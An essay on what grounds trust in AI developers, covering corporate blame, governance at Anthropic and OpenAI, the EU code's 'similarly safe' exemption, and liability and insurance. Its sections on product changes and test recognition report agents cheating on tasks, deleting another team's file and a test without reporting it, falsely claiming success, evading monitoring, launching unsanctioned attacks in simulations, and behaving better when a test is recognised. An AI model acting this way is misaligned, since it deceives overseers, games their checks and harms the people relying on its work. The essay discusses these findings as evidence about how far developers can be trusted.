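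Pouryousefi and Tallant (2025), in *On the possibility of a normative account of corporate trust*, examine whether a firm can be betrayed into blame at all, or whether people can only rely on it. The sceptical argument goes like this:

1. If someone betrays our trust, it makes sense to blame them. It makes no sense to blame a shelf.
2. It makes sense to blame something only if it can make decisions and regret them.
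3. In a firm, individual people do the deciding and the regretting.
4. Therefore we can rely on a firm but not trust it.

Volkswagen's chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, resigned after the company's emissions scandal. Blaming him is easy to understand, but most customers had bought a Volkswagen without thinking about him. Pouryousefi and Tallant compare the case to a class of schoolchildren who each talk at a moderate volume and together disturb an exam next door. The class is to blame, though no single child was loud enough to deserve blame.

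They suggest rejecting the third premise. A firm may not need feelings like a person's if its structures serve the functions that beliefs, intentions and regret serve in a person. Its decisions can also differ from those of its members. For example, a developer's rule might be to delay a model if the model is dangerous and its safeguards are inadequate, and three directors might disagree about both points.

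| Director | Is the model dangerous? | Are the safeguards inadequate? | Would delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the directors vote on the two questions separately, the rule requires a delay, even though two of the three would release the model. The delay is then the company's decision, but not the decision of most of its directors.

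Pouryousefi and Tallant offer this view as a starting point that further work could overturn. They also note that people trust banks and bankers to different degrees, which suggests that ordinary trust in a firm is more than trust in its staff. Some critics reply that only something with conscious experience can be blamed. That dispute may never end, but outsiders can still check whether a developer admits a wrong, makes amends and changes, as a person who regretted it would. If it does, they have something in the company itself on which to base their trust.

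Companies and people are trustworthy for different reasons. Competence, commitment and honest signals about what others can count on matter for both, but each changes when the one being trusted is an AI developer.

A developer has to signal its trustworthiness through its product, because users seldom meet anyone from the company. For example, a smart toy could warn parents when it gains a new ability, even if the warning interrupts the game. A competent developer also has to foresee how a product will affect people, as well as make it work.

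The biggest difference between trusting a developer and trusting a friend is the motive behind their commitment. We expect a friend to help us for reasons beyond legal obligation. But a company with a billion users can't respond to each of them personally, and its managers answer to shareholders, so laws and the fear of losing customers may be its most dependable motives.

### When the company changes

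A friend's character usually changes slowly, but a company can replace its leaders in a week. Such a change led to Anthropic's founding. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that its seven founders left OpenAI mainly because they felt its leaders were not taking safety seriously enough or trustworthy enough to control such a powerful technology. Anyone who had trusted OpenAI because those seven people worked there would have had to reconsider.

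Anthropic itself has since changed a great deal. It began in 2021 as a group of researchers, mostly from the AI safety community, and now has more than 5,000 employees. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Its market value was about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day and closer to $1 trillion nine days later.

Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned in September over safety concerns, joined more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters on the day of the listing. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that the company remains "true to our vision" of putting safety and humans at the centre. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the audience at the Nasdaq that the company's culture sets it apart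 from other technology companies.

Five people, at least three of whom have left, are a small and probably unrepresentative sample of such a large company. Their accounts are a reason to look further, but they don't prove that the culture has failed. The change in incentives is easier to establish. If Anthropic delays a model now, its executives and the many employees who own shares can see within hours what the delay has cost them. A public company also has to disclose more, and it risks lawsuits if it misleads investors. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning is candid but weak evidence of conviction, because listing the risks also protects a company from investors who later complain.

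Developers can reply that they have built institutions to keep their purpose steady as their staff and leaders change. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. In 2023 it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and gained the power to choose a growing share of its directors. At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation appoints the directors.

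These arrangements help because someone who gains nothing from a higher share price can more easily defend an expensive delay, but they have weaknesses. Under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders can sue directors for neglecting the balance they are supposed to strike, which excludes the people a dangerous model might hurt. Anthropic also designed its trust so that a large enough majority of shareholders could change its powers without the trustees' consent.

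OpenAI's history shows that a board's formal power may not be enough. In November 2023 its nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him lost their seats. Whether or not the board was right about Altman, it could not make its decision last. Outsiders should give a governance body much more weight once it has overruled management on something expensive and the decision has held.

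Hospitals and airlines also change hands, but a hospital's new owner must still meet its licence conditions, so patients depend less on the owner's character. A developer's voluntary promises give much less protection, because new leaders can rewrite them.

### When the product changes

An airline mostly flies the same types of aircraft from year to year, but only part of an AI developer's record applies to its next model. Tests by the security startup Gray Swan give an idea of how much one company's models can differ.

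Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a measure of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Each model works through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent meant to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report it. The table gives some of the results, including figures from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

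| Developer | Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated nearly eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon. In 20 tasks like Gray Swan's, a user should expect Neon to cheat once or twice and Flash to cheat 12 or 13 times. Someone who knew only that both models came from Google could not have predicted this difference. The comparison is a little unfair, since Flash belongs to an earlier generation and to Google's line of faster, cheaper models. But Hydrogen belongs to the same generation as Neon, Gray Swan dates the two only six days apart, and Hydrogen still cheated more than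 twice as often as Neon.

The developer's name was still of some use. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, so a customer who chose any recent model from either company would probably have done well on this measure. Developers may differ in how consistent their models are as well as how good they are. A company's record is a better guide to its next model if its earlier models behaved alike.

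A newer model can also be worse than its predecessors. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in simulated cybersecurity exercises. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model carried out unauthorised attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. AISI had switched off the filters meant to block such attacks, so the result applies to the model and not the product that customers received. Two months later, its successor GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's table. Because the two tests measured different things, they do not show that OpenAI fixed the problem, but they do show that judging a developer's models by a single model or test can be misleading.

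The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, connects this kind of small-scale cheating with conduct when more is at stake. Some evidence supports the connection. InternetUA describes an August study by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. A high cheating rate is therefore a bad sign, but a low rate is less reassuring because little was at stake.

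### Similar models under the EU code

Regulators can't demand every possible test of every new model, so they need a rule for when old evidence is good enough. The European Union has one in its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a voluntary code that helps companies comply with the AI Act. By default, a company that signs up to the safety chapter must have independent outside evaluators test its model. It can skip this if it shows that the model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator.

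To show that one model is similar to another, the company compares their scores on standard tests and their features, such as architecture. It will usually compare against one of its own models, because it needs to know both well. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*, if a model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer", the company also does not have to publish summaries of its safety framework and its report on the model.

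The exemption is sensible for minor updates, because repeating every test after a small correction would use up the time of the few qualified evaluators. It should not cover models with a big jump in ability, which are the ones people worry about most, because their scores would no longer be comparable.

How well this comparison works depends on which tests the company uses. Two models can be equally good at programming and still cheat at very different rates, so the tests have to cover how models behave as well as what they can do. The company should also compare each new model with one that someone tested in full. Otherwise small differences can compound unnoticed. If each of ten successive models is 5 percent more dangerous than the one before, the last is 63 percent more dangerous than the original.

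Aviation has a similar rule, and it failed badly with the Boeing 737 MAX. US regulators approved the MAX in 2017 as a new version of an aircraft that had been flying since the 1960s, and pilots who knew the previous version needed only a short course. But Boeing had added software that could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor. Crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Most new versions of old airliners have been safe, so such rules are worth keeping, as long as regulators look hardest at whatever is new.

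### When the model recognises a test

Even a thorough test is misleading if a model detects it and behaves differently as a result. Volkswagen's cars did this with software that recognised laboratory emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately. An AI model could learn to tell tests from real work during training without anyone at the company intending it. Test detection is therefore not in itself evidence that a developer is dishonest, but it makes an honest developer's results less reliable. Suppose a model recognises a share r of its tests and never cheats on those. Then

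measured cheating rate = (1 − r) × cheating rate in ordinary use

If a model recognises half of its tests and behaves well in those, a measured misbehaviour rate of 8 percent means a rate of 16 percent in ordinary use. If it recognises 90 percent of them, the same measurement means 80 percent. Outsiders do not know what share of tests a model recognises, and that share may rise as models become more capable. A falling measured rate could therefore mean that the model behaves better or that it recognises more tests.

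People also behave better when someone is watching, but friends see each other in many unguarded moments. The equivalent for AI models is to study them in real work. Researchers exposed Volkswagen by measuring its cars' exhaust on the road, and Zhang (2026) and her colleagues at Transluce did something similar in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, which examined 8,600 real coding-agent sessions. The agent seriously misrepresented its success in around 2 percent of sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in around 2 percent. One agent, asked to convert a set of software tests, deleted a test it could not convert and then reported that the conversion was complete.

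This is strong evidence about everyday coding, because the agents were doing real work for real users, but much weaker evidence about rare situations. By the rule of three, a kind of misconduct that never appeared in 8,600 sessions could still occur once in about 2,900 sessions. Few ordinary sessions give an agent the chance to do something catastrophic, and nobody should create a real chance to test it. For the most dangerous behaviour, outsiders have only simulations, which a model may recognise as tests, and limits on what a model can do if it misbehaves.

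### One failure and no way out

Trust between people survives mistakes because the losses are usually limited. Alfano and Huijts recommend starting with small "test" dependencies, which suit people who can tolerate small risks. Starting small does not work if the first betrayal could cause an irreversible disaster, because withdrawing trust afterwards would achieve nothing.

Industries whose accidents are limited become safer by investigating them. A 1 percent yearly chance of an accident need not last for fifty years, because the first accident usually leads to changes. If the first accident is irreversible, nobody gets to make those changes. Over fifty years, a constant 1 percent risk adds up to

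1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 40 percent

People can also choose their friends, but not which developers they are exposed to. If five careful developers each had a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and a sixth had a 5 percent chance, the total risk would be about 5.5 percent, nearly all of it from the sixth. Someone could have excellent reasons to trust the other five and still face most of that risk.

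Schneier argues that people have no choice but to entrust themselves to the local police, because there is no other force in town. He expects the same with AI, and would like universities, nonprofits or governments to build public models as an alternative to corporate ones. Public models would help users who want to leave a company, but they would not protect anyone from what the company builds.

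People may also be subject to an AI system that somebody else chose. In *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025) imagine a health insurer that uses AI to predict customers' illnesses and raises premiums based on the predictions. Even if independent agencies have certified the system as accurate and fair, a customer could reasonably distrust it, because the insurer makes more money if the system overestimates her risk. Paaßen and colleagues call this healthy distrust, and think it can exist alongside trust in the same system for the tasks it was built to do.

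Most reliance on AI developers does not put human survival at risk. If a developer loses a customer's data or its service goes down, the harm is limited and the customer can leave, so a track record works much as it does for any other business. People also live near dams and nuclear plants that they never agreed to. When they accept this, it is because they can act together through governments that license, inspect and close such facilities. A legislature may likewise be able to stop an AI developer from imposing risks that individuals cannot avoid on their own.

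Having a say can partly make up for being unable to leave. Alfano and Huijts describe research on plans to capture carbon dioxide and store it underground, which could put people nearby at risk. In one study, participants trusted the decision-makers more, and were more willing to accept their decision, when the public had a say alongside industry and environmental groups. In another, listening to both industry and environmental groups increased trust, but listening to only one did not. In a survey about a hypothetical storage project, trust in government affected people's overall trust much more than trust in industry did.

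These studies measure whether people trust, not whether their trust is warranted, and a consultation can be a sham. Local people protested against a Dutch storage project. They had no formal influence and the public became involved late, which reinforced the impression that only Shell would benefit. AI developers have consulted members of the public about how models should behave, but this gives the public much less influence than a say in whether to train or release a dangerous model.

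The same research suggests why people are suspicious of developers' warnings. People trusted an energy company less when it gave environmental reasons for storing carbon than when it gave economic ones, because the environmental reasons didn't fit the motives they expected it to have and so seemed less honest. An AI company that asks for a slowdown for safety reasons may also seem dishonest, even when it is sincere.

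### What hospitals and airlines have

Patients and passengers rarely know much about the character of the hospital or airline they use. They can still have good reason to trust it, because other people have duties to meet, or money or licences to lose. Some of these safeguards exist for AI developers, mostly in early forms.

| Support | Hospitals and airlines | AI developers in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
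| Personal duties | Doctors and pilots can lose their licences | No licence for researchers or executives |
| Liability | Established rules on compensation | Lawsuits, with few settled rules |
| Insurance | Required of airlines and usual for hospitals | Not required by SB 53 or the EU's AI Act |
| Incident reports | Required, often with independent investigation | Required in some cases; outside investigation mostly voluntary |
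| Shared experience | Many decades | About four years of mass use |

A surgeon owes her patients duties that the hospital's owner cannot order her to ignore. Staff at an AI company who object to a decision can complain or, like Coxon, resign. Schneier criticises AI laws for regulating the AI rather than the people behind it. The EU code partly meets this objection by requiring companies to assign internal responsibility for overseeing and managing each part of the risk, and to protect whistleblowers. But the duties still fall on the company, and nobody loses the right to work in AI for neglecting them.

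The code also requires companies to report serious incidents to regulators, within two days if they affect critical infrastructure, and to keep detailed safety records for at least ten years, twice as long as Anthropic has existed. The European Commission says the safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regards the chapter as a minimum standard that could influence practice worldwide. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, but Meta refused.

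Liability for harm caused by AI is growing too. Under an international convention, airlines must compensate passengers for death or injury, up to a set amount, even if the airline was not at fault. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. People injured by a defective AI system will be able to claim compensation without proving that the company was negligent. They must still show that the system was defective and caused the harm, which may be hard if they can't see how it works.

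Insurance would give insurers a financial reason to inspect a developer's precautions, since they would have to pay for harm from any danger they overlooked. But insurers set prices from past losses, and there are few in AI. No insurer could pay for a catastrophe on the scale that developers themselves warn about, so even a well-insured developer would be covered mainly for smaller harms.

Of the supports for trust in an established institution, experience takes the longest to acquire. Developers could fairly point out that airlines once lacked these supports too. Scheduled passenger flights began in the 1910s, but governments did not agree on international liability rules until 1929. Much of what makes flying safe today came from studying crashes. But early airliners carried few people, and almost everyone who died in a crash had chosen to fly.
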